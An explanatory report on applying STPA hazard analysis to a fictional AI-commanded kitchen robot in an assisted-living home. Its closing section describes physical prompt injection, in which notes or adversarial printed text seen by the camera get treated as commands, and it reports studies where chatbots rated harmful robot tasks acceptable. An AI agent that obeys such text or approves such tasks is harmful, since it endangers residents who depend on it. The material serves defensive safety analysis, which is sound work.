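# System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Robots Commanded by AI Agents

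## What the method is, and the robot used as an example

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method. Engineers use it to work out how a system could injure someone or cause some other serious loss, and to write requirements that prevent this. It treats accidents as failures of control. Control can fail because a part breaks, but it can also fail while every part works, because one part acts on wrong information or two parts interfere with each other.

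The method is based on a theory of accidents that Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published in 2004. The usual guide to using the method is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). They thank people at Boeing, Ford, Embraer, the US Air Force and elsewhere for comments, which gives some idea of who uses it. In March 2025, SAE International, a standards body best known for its work on cars and aircraft, published a formal standard, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). The standard covers what an analysis requires, and a companion document covers how to carry one out, according to the MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025).

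A robot that takes its commands from an AI system is a good candidate for STPA because it can cause harm without any part failing. It may pour boiling water over someone's hand because the command was wrong for the situation, even though its motors, joints and cameras all work correctly.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

Engineers have mostly analysed hazards part by part or event by event. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they identify how each component could fail and trace the effects on the whole system. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it.

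Both lend themselves to calculation. If a pump and its backup fail independently, the chance of losing both is the product of their individual chances of failure. But Leveson and Thomas point out that such calculations describe the whole system only if its components operate independently and behave the same alone as they do together. There must also be no feedback loops among the components, and an analyst must be able to examine their interactions two at a time. The electromechanical equipment of earlier decades came close enough to meeting these conditions, but they argue that software and people do not.

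The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, shows why the pump-and-backup calculation can fail when the parts are computers. *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (Leveson, 2004) describes how the main and backup guidance computers received the same unexpected input value and both shut themselves down, as they were designed to do on an error. A backup is a sensible defence against random hardware faults, which the designers had in mind, but it doesn't protect against a design error that is present in both computers from the start.

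Leveson has used another spacecraft, NASA's Mars Polar Lander, as an example in several works. It was due to land in December 1999, slowed first by a parachute and then by descent engines. The engines had to shut off within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. Each of its three legs therefore carried a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. Engineers knew that these sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres above the ground.

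The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from the laboratory that managed the mission, reconstructs what probably followed. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown whenever two consecutive readings were positive. In tests, the false signal often lasted long enough to cover two readings. The software would then have kept that record while the lander continued to fall. It was designed to act on touchdown signals only once the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres, when it also checked the sensors for faults. But the check could detect only a signal present at that moment. The legs had settled long before, so the sensors would have passed, and the software would have shut down the engines at once because the touchdown record remained in memory. The lander, already falling at about 13 metres per second, would have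 hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

This account is a reconstruction, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The board listed six other explanations as plausible, though it had little doubt about this one.

According to Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), no component failed, in the sense that every component met its specified requirements. The board's findings mostly support this, but the requirements for the whole system did prohibit using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground. That sentence was never copied into the specification the programmers worked from. Another requirement, which did reach them, was to read the sensors early to keep the processor load steady. The program therefore met its own specification but not the system requirements. Whether or not that counts as a component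 failure, testing the program against its own specification would have found nothing wrong. Engineers corrected the code for the next lander by adding a single line that cleared the old record before each new reading.

However, the case is weaker evidence against the older methods than it first appears. Ten weeks before the landing, NASA had lost a sister spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, and in response a team of more than 50 senior engineers drew up a fault tree for the descent. It included a premature touchdown signal, but the JPL Special Review Board reports that the contractor's description of the software and its testing left the team with no concerns, so they did not pursue it. After the lander was lost, a fault tree also led reviewers to a separate error in the software that was meant to switch to a backup radio receiver. Leveson nonetheless objects to the board's advice to use more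 FMEA and fault trees, arguing that engineers devised these techniques for hardware that wears out at random and that they do little against design errors. That seems too strong for this accident, since the fault tree did include the right event, though it did not lead anyone to ask what the program would have in memory at 40 metres, and why. STPA is meant to make analysts ask that kind of question every time.

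Leveson retells an accident at a batch chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm. When a signal came in that a gearbox was low on oil, the computer did both. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a low rate, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air through the relief valve. Freezing the controls was reasonable at most times but dangerous just after catalyst had been added. A more reliable computer would have followed the same instruction.

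### STAMP and the control loop

Leveson's theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), explains accidents as the result of inadequate control of a system's behaviour, whether or not a part has broken. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but Leveson argues that it makes no sense to call the valve safe or unsafe without knowing what plant it is in. Safety engineers therefore aim to impose constraints on the system's behaviour, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum pressure in a well, and to ensure that something in the system enforces them.

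The basic unit of the theory is a control loop, which five terms describe. A *controller* is a person, program or device that gives commands, called *control actions*, to a process and receives information, called *feedback*, from it. The *process model* is what the controller takes to be true of the process and its surroundings. It may be a few variables in a program or a person's mental picture. The *control algorithm* is the written or learned rule the controller uses to choose its next command.

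In these terms, the Mars Polar Lander's controller was the landing software, and the control action was to shut down the engines. Feedback came from the leg sensors and the radar. The control algorithm, to cut the engines once the lander was on the ground, was correct. The process model was wrong because it included a touchdown that had not happened. The engineers had expected the misleading feedback that caused this error, but the program had no way to discard it. At the English reactor, the fault was in the control algorithm, which did not account for what the reactor was doing when the alarm came.

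The same terms apply to people. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals held up well in the real aircraft. When a real aircraft comes to a halt, its nose dips slightly, and pilots feel this and ease off the brakes. The simulator's software left out the dip, so pilots kept pressing the pedals longer and harder than necessary. The remedy was to restore the missing feedback, whereas someone looking for a faulty component would have blamed the pedals or the pilots.

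In STAMP, control includes management, maintenance procedures and government regulation as well as computers and pilots. Leveson presented the theory in 2004 as a hypothesis that systems theory is a useful way to analyse accidents, and that is the right way to treat it. Analysts can describe nearly any accident as a failure of control once it has happened, so the descriptions above do not prove the theory. Its value depends on whether it helps analysts find problems before an accident.

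### The four steps of STPA

STPA is a procedure for applying STAMP, a theory of how accidents happen, to a system that has not yet had an accident. Leveson and Thomas divide the procedure into four steps.

1. The analysts define the purpose of the analysis, which means agreeing on the losses to prevent and on the hazards, the states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of all the controllers with their commands and their feedback, ordered by authority.
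3. They go through the control actions one by one and look for unsafe control actions, that is, situations in which giving or withholding a command would lead to a hazard.
4. They write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would issue an unsafe control action, or why a safe one would not take proper effect.

Steps 3 and 4 both produce design requirements. For the Mars Polar Lander, an analyst in step 3 would list "the software shuts down the engines while the lander is still above the ground" as an unsafe control action. This requires no knowledge of the leg sensors. In step 4, the analyst would look for what could make the software register a touchdown too early. Reviewing the leg feedback with the engineers who had tested the legs would have given the analyst a fair chance of learning about the false signal, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Leveson and Thomas also make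 a broader claim, a strong one to make about their own method, that STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more in every comparison.

An analysis can begin before most design decisions are made. Step 3 needs only one controller, one control action and one controlled process, and analysts can refine the diagram as the design develops. They can also apply the method to a finished design to look for gaps such as missing feedback.

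### How AI systems command robots

Robots have traditionally used separate modules for perception, planning and control. AI models now take over some or all of that work in three main ways. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives early examples of these.

In one arrangement, engineers build skills in advance, such as driving to the sink or grasping a cup, and a language model selects which one the robot uses next to carry out a request. SayCan, an early system of this type, used a language model as a high-level planner and relied on the robot's existing skills for movement.

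In other systems, such as the one in Code as Policies, the language model turns an instruction into a program that the robot runs. This gives the model more freedom than choosing from a list of skills would. A program can repeat an action until some condition holds, or calculate a position that no engineer entered beforehand. The robot may also run the program before anyone has read it.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, without the intermediate layer. RT-2, which Li and colleagues treat as the turning point, converted each continuous control signal into one of a fixed set of values and generated these values one after another, as a language model generates words. Its developers trained it on web material and recorded robot demonstrations. Some later VLAs output continuous values, and some predict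 a series of future movements from a single observation, which makes the motion smoother but means that the robot observes the scene less often. Li and colleagues think VLAs are becoming the dominant approach for general-purpose robots.

These arrangements differ in how easily an analyst can list the control actions for an STPA. Ready-made skills come as a list that the analyst can go through line by line. With generated code, the analyst can still list the functions that a program may call, but the order and the numbers are not fixed in advance. A VLA produces a stream of small movements with no named commands at this level, so the analyst has to decide which stretches to treat as a command. One robot can also combine these arrangements, for example with a language model that calls skills and a VLA that carries out each one.

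### The kitchen robot

The example robot used throughout this report is fictional. It has a wheeled base and one arm, and it works in the kitchen of an assisted-living home, among residents who need some help with everyday tasks. Its numbers are also invented, chosen to be plausible and easy to calculate with.

The robot is commanded by an AI agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly reads its inputs, chooses an action and receives the result. This agent calls ready-made skills. It can affect the kitchen only through seven kinds of tool call, which are structured commands that it sends to the robot's software.

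| Tool call | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| `go_to` | drives to a place in the kitchen |
| `pick` | takes hold of an object |
| `place` | puts down the object it is holding |
| `pour` | pours from a container it is holding |
| `set_hob` | sets the heat of the cooking hob |
| `hand_over` | gives an object to a person |
| `stop` | stops moving |

The agent makes a decision about every 6 seconds, which is quick enough for making tea but very slow for avoiding a collision. The base drives at 0.5 metres per second, a slow walking pace, so it can travel 3 metres between decisions, which is most of the way across many kitchens.

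Two other controllers can therefore step in. A remote operator, a person who is not in the kitchen, can intervene when something looks wrong. There is also a safety controller, a separate, simple and certified device that slows or stops the robot whatever the AI agent commands. It reacts in 0.2 seconds, and the base brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The distance the robot needs in order to stop is the distance it covers during the reaction time plus the distance it covers while braking:

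d = v × t + v² / (2a) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5² / (2 × 1) = 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.225 metres

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. Once the safety controller has detected someone in the way, the robot stops in a little under 23 centimetres. If a resident steps in front of the robot just after the agent has sent `go_to`, the agent may not take her into account for another 6 seconds. Until then, her safety depends on the safety controller or on an operator who happens to be watching.

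## Losses and hazards: what must not happen

In the first step of STPA, analysts list the losses and hazards that the system must prevent. For a robot in a home, these lists have to cover collisions as well as accidents such as the kitchen filling with smoke because the robot left a pan on the hob. A short stopping distance protects a resident from the collision but not from the smoke. Every later result refers back to these lists, so anything missing from them is likely to stay missing.

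### Losses

Leveson and Thomas define a loss as an outcome that involves something stakeholders value and is unacceptable to them. Death and injury are losses, and pollution, a failed mission or a leak of private information can be too. To find the losses, they suggest identifying the stakeholders, asking what each of them values, and restating each value as a loss.

For the kitchen robot, the stakeholders include the residents, their families, the care staff and the company that runs the home. A resident values her health and her belongings. She also values getting lunch when she needs it, and not having strangers watch her eat it. The example uses four losses:

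- L-1: injury or death
- L-2: damage to property
- L-3: loss of help that a resident depends on
- L-4: loss of privacy or dignity

Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components or causes at this point, so the list includes no arm, camera or language model, and "brake failure" and "human error" don't belong on it. They also want analysts to record what they leave out. This example leaves out the manufacturer's reputation, which a real company would probably want to include.

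L-3 is easy to overlook because it can conflict with L-1. A robot that stops halfway across the kitchen and stays there can't run into anyone, but it may leave a resident without a meal that she has to eat with her medication. Collision sensors won't detect this problem, and if injury and damage were the only losses, switching the robot off would look like the safest option.

### What counts as a hazard

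In STPA, a hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas distinguish hazards from losses because designers control only part of what happens. Engineers at a nuclear power plant can't choose the wind and may have no say over where the nearest town is, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material. That release is a hazard even if the wind carries the material away from the town and nobody is harmed.

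The analysts therefore have to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts over which the designers have some control. For the kitchen robot, these are the robot and its software, the AI agent, the safety controller, and the remote operator with her equipment and procedures. The residents are outside the boundary because the designers can't control how steady a resident is on her feet or when she crosses the room. The designers have to assume that she will cross at a bad moment.

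A well-formed hazard has to pass three tests:

- **It is a state of the whole system.** "The camera fails" is a possible cause inside one component. "A resident is unsteady on her feet" is a condition outside the designers' control.
- **It leads to a loss in some worst-case surroundings.** It doesn't have to do so every time.
- **It is a state that the designers never want.** An aircraft in flight could crash if conditions were bad enough, but an airline can't operate without putting aircraft in that state.

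A hazard is also distinct from the loss it can lead to. Boiling water within a resident's reach is a hazard that someone can still correct, but "a resident has a scald" describes an injury that has already happened.

Leveson and Thomas also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, as in "the robot moves unsafely." The list of hazards is supposed to define what "unsafe" means, so this wording gives a programmer nothing to check. They suggest a limit of about seven to ten hazards, since people can't easily review a long list or notice what is missing from it.

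### The other meaning of "hazard"

Machinery engineers use the word "hazard" differently. In ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, a hazard is a "potential source of harm", and harm means physical injury or damage to health, according to Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022). This widespread definition also appears in Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of electrical terms, which takes it from a guide for writers of safety standards and gives cutting, crushing and electric shock hazards as examples.

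Under ISO 12100, a kitchen knife is a hazard even in a drawer, and so is a kettle of boiling water. In STPA, neither is a hazard, because a kitchen needs sharp knives and hot water and nobody is trying to eliminate them. The STPA hazard would be a state such as the robot swinging the knife past someone's hand too fast to stop.

Some standards have a second term that is closer in meaning to an STPA hazard. ISO 14971, which covers medical devices, uses "hazardous situation", which the Johner Institute, a consultancy, explains as a situation in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. A resident standing within reach of a moving blade is in a hazardous situation. STPA hazards are still broader, because they can lead to any loss that the stakeholders have chosen to prevent, including loss of privacy.

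ISO 12100 also differs in scope because it excludes damage to property, domestic animals and the environment (ISO, 2010). A draft revision, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2025), keeps the exclusion. An analyst who used only ISO 12100 would have no place for L-2, and L-4 would fall outside the standard's definition of harm.

The machinery definition is still useful, because a list of sharp, hot, heavy and electrically live things helps a team check that it hasn't overlooked a dangerous object. But a team that uses both methods on one robot should state which meaning of "hazard" it intends. Otherwise, two engineers could agree that they have "dealt with the knife hazard" when one means a blade guard and the other means a speed limit.

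### The kitchen robot's hazards and constraints

The example uses four hazards, each linked to the losses it could cause, so that anyone can later trace a design requirement back to the harm it should prevent.

Leveson and Thomas then turn each hazard into a system-level constraint, a condition the system must satisfy to prevent the hazard. Usually this only requires negating the statement of the hazard.

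| Hazard | Losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The robot, or a thing it holds, moves near a person too fast to stop before contact | L-1, L-2 | SC-1: Near a person, the robot and anything it holds must move slowly enough to stop before contact |
| H-2: The robot brings about a dangerous condition, such as fire, toxic gas, or exposure to electric shock or scalding | L-1, L-2, L-3 | SC-2: The robot must not bring about a dangerous condition of this kind |
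| H-3: The robot leaves a resident without something she needs for safety | L-1, L-3, L-4 | SC-3: The robot must not leave a resident without anything she needs for safety |
| H-4: Images or speech that the robot picks up reach people not entitled to them | L-4 | SC-4: Images and speech must reach only people entitled to them |

Some of the links are less obvious. H-2 leads to L-3 because a fire can close the kitchen for weeks. H-3 leads to L-4 because a resident who has to call for help to leave her chair has lost some dignity, even if she never falls.

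The constraints don't specify solutions. SC-2 does not call for a hob with a timer, because at this stage something else might work better, such as a hob that the robot can't switch on. Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for when prevention has failed. In the kitchen, one such constraint would be that if a dangerous condition arises, the system must detect it and alert the staff in time for them to act.

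A broad hazard such as H-2 can be hard to work with. Analysts can divide it into sub-hazards by asking what they would need to control in order to prevent it. In this kitchen, they would need to control heat, liquids, electricity and cleaning products:

- H-2.1: A hob ring stays on with nothing cooking on it.
- H-2.2: Hot liquid goes anywhere other than into a suitable container.
- H-2.3: Water reaches a socket or an appliance that is switched on.
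- H-2.4: Cleaning products that give off toxic gas together come into contact.

Each sub-hazard gives a more specific constraint. For H-2.1, the constraint could be that a ring must switch off within a set number of seconds after the pan leaves it. The number can be filled in later. In their aircraft example, Leveson and Thomas mark such values "to be determined", which records that someone still has to find them.

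H-1 already has numbers, and they show how much the worst-case surroundings matter. The robot needs 0.225 metres to stop from 0.5 metres per second, which is enough if the person in front of it is standing still. Stopping takes 0.7 seconds, made up of 0.2 seconds to react and 0.5 seconds to brake. A visitor walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second covers 0.7 metres in that time. To stop before they meet, the robot has to start reacting when the gap is

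0.225 + 1 × 0.7 = 0.925 metres

This is about four times the distance for a person standing still, although nothing about the robot has changed.

### Four hard cases

**"The model hallucinates."** A language model hallucinates when it produces a false statement as if it were true. This is a cause, so it belongs in step 4 of the analysis. If the agent reports that the hob is off when it is on, and the robot then leaves the ring burning, the hazard is H-2. If the agent invents the origin of a soup recipe, the error is of the same kind but endangers nobody.

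Listing hallucination as a hazard would also narrow the search for causes. The ring could stay on because the camera image was out of date, because a resident said "leave it" about something else, or because the command to switch it off never arrived. An analyst who starts with the burning ring has reason to look for all of these, whereas starting with hallucination may lead the analyst to find only the model's errors and conclude that a more accurate model would solve the problem.

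**"The agent obeys a harmful request."** This is also a cause, and the word "harmful" has the same weakness as "unsafe". The analyst has to ask what state the request would create. A request to put a resident's walking frame in the store room could lead to H-3, and a request to send a video of her to a stranger would lead to H-4.

The robot can reach the same states without any harmful request. It might put the frame away because someone asked it to tidy up, or because the agent decided the frame was in the robot's path. A rule requiring the agent to refuse harmful requests would not cover either case, but SC-3 covers both.

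**"The robot holds a knife"** fails the third test because holding a knife is a normal state in this kitchen, where the robot has to lay the table and put away the washing-up. The answer depends on what the robot is for. If its designers decided that it should never handle blades, holding one would become a state to prevent.

H-1 covers a knife that moves too fast near someone, but not one that is still. The robot could stand motionless with a blade pointing outwards at waist height, and a resident could stumble onto it. This hazard fits best under H-2, with an exposed blade added to the examples there. Leveson and Thomas expect such changes, since analysts can revise the hazards whenever later work turns up something new.

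**A hand-over.** An obvious way to write H-1 would have been "the robot comes too close to a person", on the model of the minimum distance between aircraft. The robot would then be in a hazardous state every time it gave someone a cup of tea. What makes closeness dangerous is speed, so H-1 ties the two together. Rearranging the stopping formula gives the highest speed v from which the robot can stop within a gap g, where t is the reaction time and a the deceleration:

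v = √(a²t² + 2ag) − at

If the arm brakes as effectively as the base, the robot's permitted speed is 0.29 metres per second when the cup is 10 centimetres from a motionless hand, 0.17 at 5 centimetres, 0.08 at 2 centimetres and zero at zero distance. The robot should therefore stop with the cup just within the resident's reach and let her make contact by taking it. Stopping there also allows for the chance that she moves her hand forward at the wrong moment.

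### Harm without a collision

Only one of the four hazards, H-1, involves a collision. Much of the work on robot safety rightly concerns collisions, since a moving machine can injure people, but the robot could also leave the hob on, put a walking frame out of reach or send a video to the wrong person without touching anybody. The safety controller wouldn't necessarily help, because stopping the robot doesn't turn off the hob or bring back the frame.

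*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and poisoning, and on ordinary chores such as making coffee for comparison. The models did worst on the task of taking away a mobility aid, such as a walking frame or wheelchair.

The researchers tested four chatbots available in December 2023, without using a robot. Their prompt described a language model controlling a robot that had arms, accurate text descriptions from a vision system and the ability to talk to people. Each chatbot had to fill in a table with one row for each task. In one version of the test, it rated only how difficult the task was, from "feasible and easy" to "conceptually impossible". In the other, it also marked the task as acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers ran each version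 once on each chatbot.

| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 8 | 17 |
| Copilot with GPT-4 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| HuggingChat with Llama 2 | 10 | 13 |

The only harmful task that all four rated acceptable was moving people's mobility aids into a corner, so this was Copilot's one failure in the first column. The researchers count the answer as a failure because the prompt left out whether the owners had agreed, and people who rely on these aids can't go anywhere without them.

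The wording of a task strongly affected whether the chatbots accepted it. All four rejected "sexual predation" under that name, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. In the kitchen, nobody is likely to ask the robot to endanger a resident, but someone could easily ask it to clear the walking frames out of the way before lunch, which could endanger residents who rely on them.

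The second column is weaker evidence than the first. The chatbots had no column for acceptability in that version, so they could object only by calling a task impossible or by departing from the format. A robot with arms can steal a credit card, so a chatbot that rated this feasible was arguably correct, but the researchers treat that rating as a form of approval. When they added the acceptability column, wrong ratings, counting both approvals of harmful tasks and refusals of harmless chores, fell from roughly a fifth of the total to an eighth.

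The researchers also count a model as unsafe if it rates even one harmful task acceptable, just as engineers would ground an aircraft if a critical part failed in its first few tests. That is a defensible rule for deciding whether to deploy a model, but one run can't show how often the model would fail. Approving a task listed in a table is also different from carrying it out, which other studies have tested directly. *LLM-powered robots are prone to discriminatory and dangerous behavior* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the researchers acknowledge real robots have additional components but maintain that a robot relying only on such a model would be unsafe.

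The four chatbots in the 2024 paper are now almost three years old, so their scores are a poor guide to how a model released in 2026 would behave, for better or worse. They were already nearly two years old in 2025, when the paper's journal version (Hundt et al., 2025) came out and King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* called robots run by popular models "currently unsafe" for general use.

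H-3 belongs on the list of hazards whichever model commands the robot, because a robot that can pick things up and drive away with them can leave someone without her walking frame. How likely that is depends on the model, so an analyst who needs to know will have to test the one the robot uses.

Other results from the study don't fit any of the four hazards. In a separate experiment on discrimination, Azeem and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, what expression a robot's face should have when it sees a particular kind of person. GPT-3.5 chose sadness for blind and paralysed people, and Mistral 7B chose disgust for Christians, Muslims and Jews. When asked to choose someone to help cook dinner, GPT-3.5 almost always chose a person without a disability over a person with one, whatever the disability. In an assisted-living home, either kind of behaviour would cause a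 loss of dignity, which is part of L-4, even though no image or speech had reached the wrong person.

King's College London also reports that several models rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife. A robot could do this slowly and from two metres away, so H-1 would not apply.

Analysts can look for such gaps by checking whether each loss could happen without any hazard on the list. Here they would find at least two cases, a robot that frightens or humiliates a resident and one that breaks a vase in an empty room. A real team should add a hazard for each or record why it chose not to. This example keeps to four hazards so that the later steps are easy to follow.

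## The control structure: where the AI agent sits

In the second step of STPA, analysts draw the control structure to work out who or what should prevent the listed hazards, such as a hob ring burning with nothing on it. An AI agent makes this diagram harder to draw because commands and other information can reach the agent through the same microphone, camera and stream of text.

### Rules for drawing the diagram

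In a control structure, each controller sits above whatever it commands. Downward arrows are control actions, upward arrows are feedback, and horizontal arrows are other information that controllers exchange. One box can be both a controller and a controlled process. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, an aircraft's automation commands the physical systems below it and takes commands from the crew above it. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to AI, explains that a controller may be an organisation, so a company can have its own box.

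The diagram shows functions and leaves out the physical connections. A remote pilot's command to a drone may pass through a button, a network switch, a radio transmitter and a satellite, but analysts draw a single arrow from pilot to drone and label it with the type of command. For the kitchen robot, the right label would be "heat setting" rather than "Wi-Fi message".

An arrow shows only that the design includes a way to send the command, not that the receiver obeys it. In later steps, analysts examine whether the command arrives and what the receiver does with it. Leveson and Thomas add that designers may not always want the receiver to obey, since a pilot can have good reason to disregard an instruction from air traffic control.

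Analysts start with a few large boxes and divide them as they learn more. They give each controller responsibilities, the things it must do so that all the controllers together keep to the safety constraints. They then use these responsibilities to work out what each controller's process model must include and what feedback it needs. In Leveson and Thomas's example, the computer that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes is responsible for pulsing the brakes during a skid. Its process model must therefore include whether the aircraft is skidding, and it needs feedback such as wheel speeds to determine this.

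Drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose a flaw. It may show that a controller has to make a decision without the feedback it needs, or that two controllers can send conflicting commands to the same device with nothing to settle the conflict.

### The kitchen robot's control structure

The least detailed version of the kitchen robot's diagram has people and companies at the top, the AI agent and other software in the middle, and the robot and kitchen at the bottom. Dividing these boxes gives the structure below.

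| Controller | Responsibility | Commands | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Supply a language model that behaves as described | Releases or withdraws model versions | Test results, incident reports | How the model behaves in general |
| Robot maker | Decide what the agent can do and where images go | Prompt, list of tools, speed limits, updates | Logs, fault reports | How homes use the robot, which version each robot runs |
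| Remote operator | Step in when the agent can't cope | Takes over or hands back control, sends tool calls | Camera images, agent's log, alarms | Where the robot and residents are, what the robot is doing |
| Resident | None that the design relies on | Requests to the agent, stop button | What she sees and hears | What the robot is about to do |
| AI agent | Carry out requests within SC-1 to SC-4 | The seven tool calls | Images, speech, tool results | Where people and things are, whether the hob is on, current requests |
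| Skill software | Carry out one tool call or report why it can't | Paths and grips to the motion controller, heat setting to the hob | Robot's position, grip force, heat setting | Map of the kitchen, progress of the current call |
| Motion controller | Move the wheels and joints as instructed | Motor commands | Wheel and joint positions | Current position and speed of each part |
| Safety controller | Keep to SC-1 | Slows or stops the robot | Its own distance and speed sensors, stop button | Distance to the nearest person, current speed |

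The robot and the kitchen come last, as the process that all the others control. The resident is outside the system boundary but appears here because her requests and the stop button cross it.

Most commands pass from the agent to the skill software, then to the motion controller and the motors. The lower part of this chain is much the same in robots without a language model. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015), which applied STPA to surgical robots, describes the same loop. A controller sends motor commands, sensors return the motors' positions, and the controller uses these values to update its estimate of the joints' state.

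Some commands bypass the agent. The operator's tool calls go straight to the skill software, so they work even if the agent would have ignored her. The safety controller is outside the chain and acts on the motors directly, and only the robot maker can change its limits. The robot as first described had no stop button, and the diagram shows why it needs one. Without the button, a resident could stop the robot only by telling the agent, which might not make its next decision for 6 seconds.

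The table also shows that the controllers cover the four safety constraints unevenly. SC-1, on speed near people, has a dedicated controller with its own sensors. For SC-2, on fire and similar dangers, the skill software has access to the heat setting, but only the agent and the operator can see what is on the ring. SC-3, on leaving a resident without something she needs, depends on the agent and the operator alone, because nothing below the agent has a record of whose walking frame is whose. SC-4, on images and speech, depends mainly on the robot maker, who decides where they go, and the operator, who sees them.

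The burning ring (H-2.1) is a good test of whether the agent gets enough feedback. The agent has to turn a ring off when the pan leaves it, so it must know whether the ring is on and whether there is a pan on it. The hob reports its heat setting, but the agent can check for a pan only through the robot's camera, which leaves when the robot does. If a resident then lifts the pan off, the agent's process model still includes a pan. Analysts can note this gap now and decide later whether the hob needs its own sensor.

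### Is the language model a controller?

The language model is only part of the controller, because it produces text and cannot move the robot by itself. A program around it assembles the prompt, the camera images and the results of earlier actions, then passes the model's output to the skill software as a tool call. The controller in the diagram is therefore the whole agent, meaning the model, its prompt, this program and the tool definitions. A diagram that showed only the model would hide important changes, because a new prompt or an additional tool changes the controller even when the model stays the same.

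The trained model and the prompt together serve as the control algorithm. The process model is harder to locate. Part of it is in the context window, the text and images the model receives before choosing an action. The rest is in the trained weights, which hold general knowledge such as the fact that a pan on a lit burner is hot. An engineer could have read the Mars lander's touchdown record out of its memory, but nobody can read out a language model's process model that way. Analysts instead fill in the agent's process model with the facts it needs to have right, then examine in later steps how it could get them wrong.

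The agent is also a controlled process. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, note that AI systems can have both roles. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) places a coding agent in a hierarchy with a safety and security team at the top, followed by a software engineer, the agent, and the company's code. In one of its scenarios, a controller correctly sees the need to act but must follow a decision procedure that takes too long. The kitchen's operator would be in that position if she had to phone a manager before stopping the robot, which moves half a metre every second.

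### Is a resident's request a command?

Whether a request is a control action or feedback depends on what it asks for. Leveson and Thomas associate control with pursuing a goal, supervising the result and having authority, and note that being able to trigger a response is not enough. When a pilot declares an emergency, air traffic control has to respond, but the pilot has not taken command of it, so the emergency call is feedback in the diagram.

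By this test, "make me a cup of tea" is a command, because the resident decides what she drinks and can see whether it arrives. Her request to put a neighbour's walking frame in the store room is only an input, because she has no authority over the frame. The agent should still consider the request, since the frame may be blocking the door. "There's smoke" is feedback, even though it needs a faster response than the request for tea.

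The diagram therefore needs two arrows from the resident to the agent, one for requests about her own food, drink and belongings and one for all other requests. Both kinds of request arrive as speech through the same microphone, so the agent has to identify the speaker to tell them apart. Its process model therefore also needs the speaker's identity, which the design so far has no reliable way to supply.

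### Text that acts as a command

Suppose a carer leaves a note on the fridge asking the cleaners to move all the walking frames to the store room. The robot's camera picks up the note, the agent reads it correctly, and the robot moves the frames. The note reached the agent as feedback about the kitchen, but the agent acted on it as a command. The carer didn't mean to command the robot and doesn't find out that she did.

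Leveson and Thomas tell beginners that mistaking a command for feedback seldom matters, because step 4 examines faulty feedback and finds the same problems. That reassurance holds when an arrow only has the wrong label, but it is weaker here, because the analysts may have drawn one arrow for "camera images" and considered only whether the images are sharp and up to date.

In their survey of attacks on such robots, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) separate the two problems. In one, someone corrupts the image, for example with a printed pattern that confuses the vision system. In the other, the robot reads real text correctly, and the mistake is giving that text authority over its actions. More accurate vision doesn't solve the second problem, and neither does a filter for malicious text, because the note on the fridge isn't malicious.

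Researchers have mostly studied deliberate versions of this. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) considers notices on counters and labels on appliances, but its experiments added the text directly to the robot's list of observations. The paper acknowledges that its attack rates are therefore an upper bound, since a camera would misread some of the text. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 adversarial texts, some of which impersonated an authority, on an object-sorting robot in three physical layouts.

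They also tried simple defences. One used the prompt and was 75 to 100 per cent effective, depending on the model. Another masked any text in the image before the model received it, and was 100 per cent effective in their tests. Masking removes the path from the diagram, whereas the prompt leaves it in place and relies on the model to ignore the text. But masking also stops a kitchen robot from reading labels, so it can't tell bleach from vinegar, which give off toxic gas when mixed (H-2.4).

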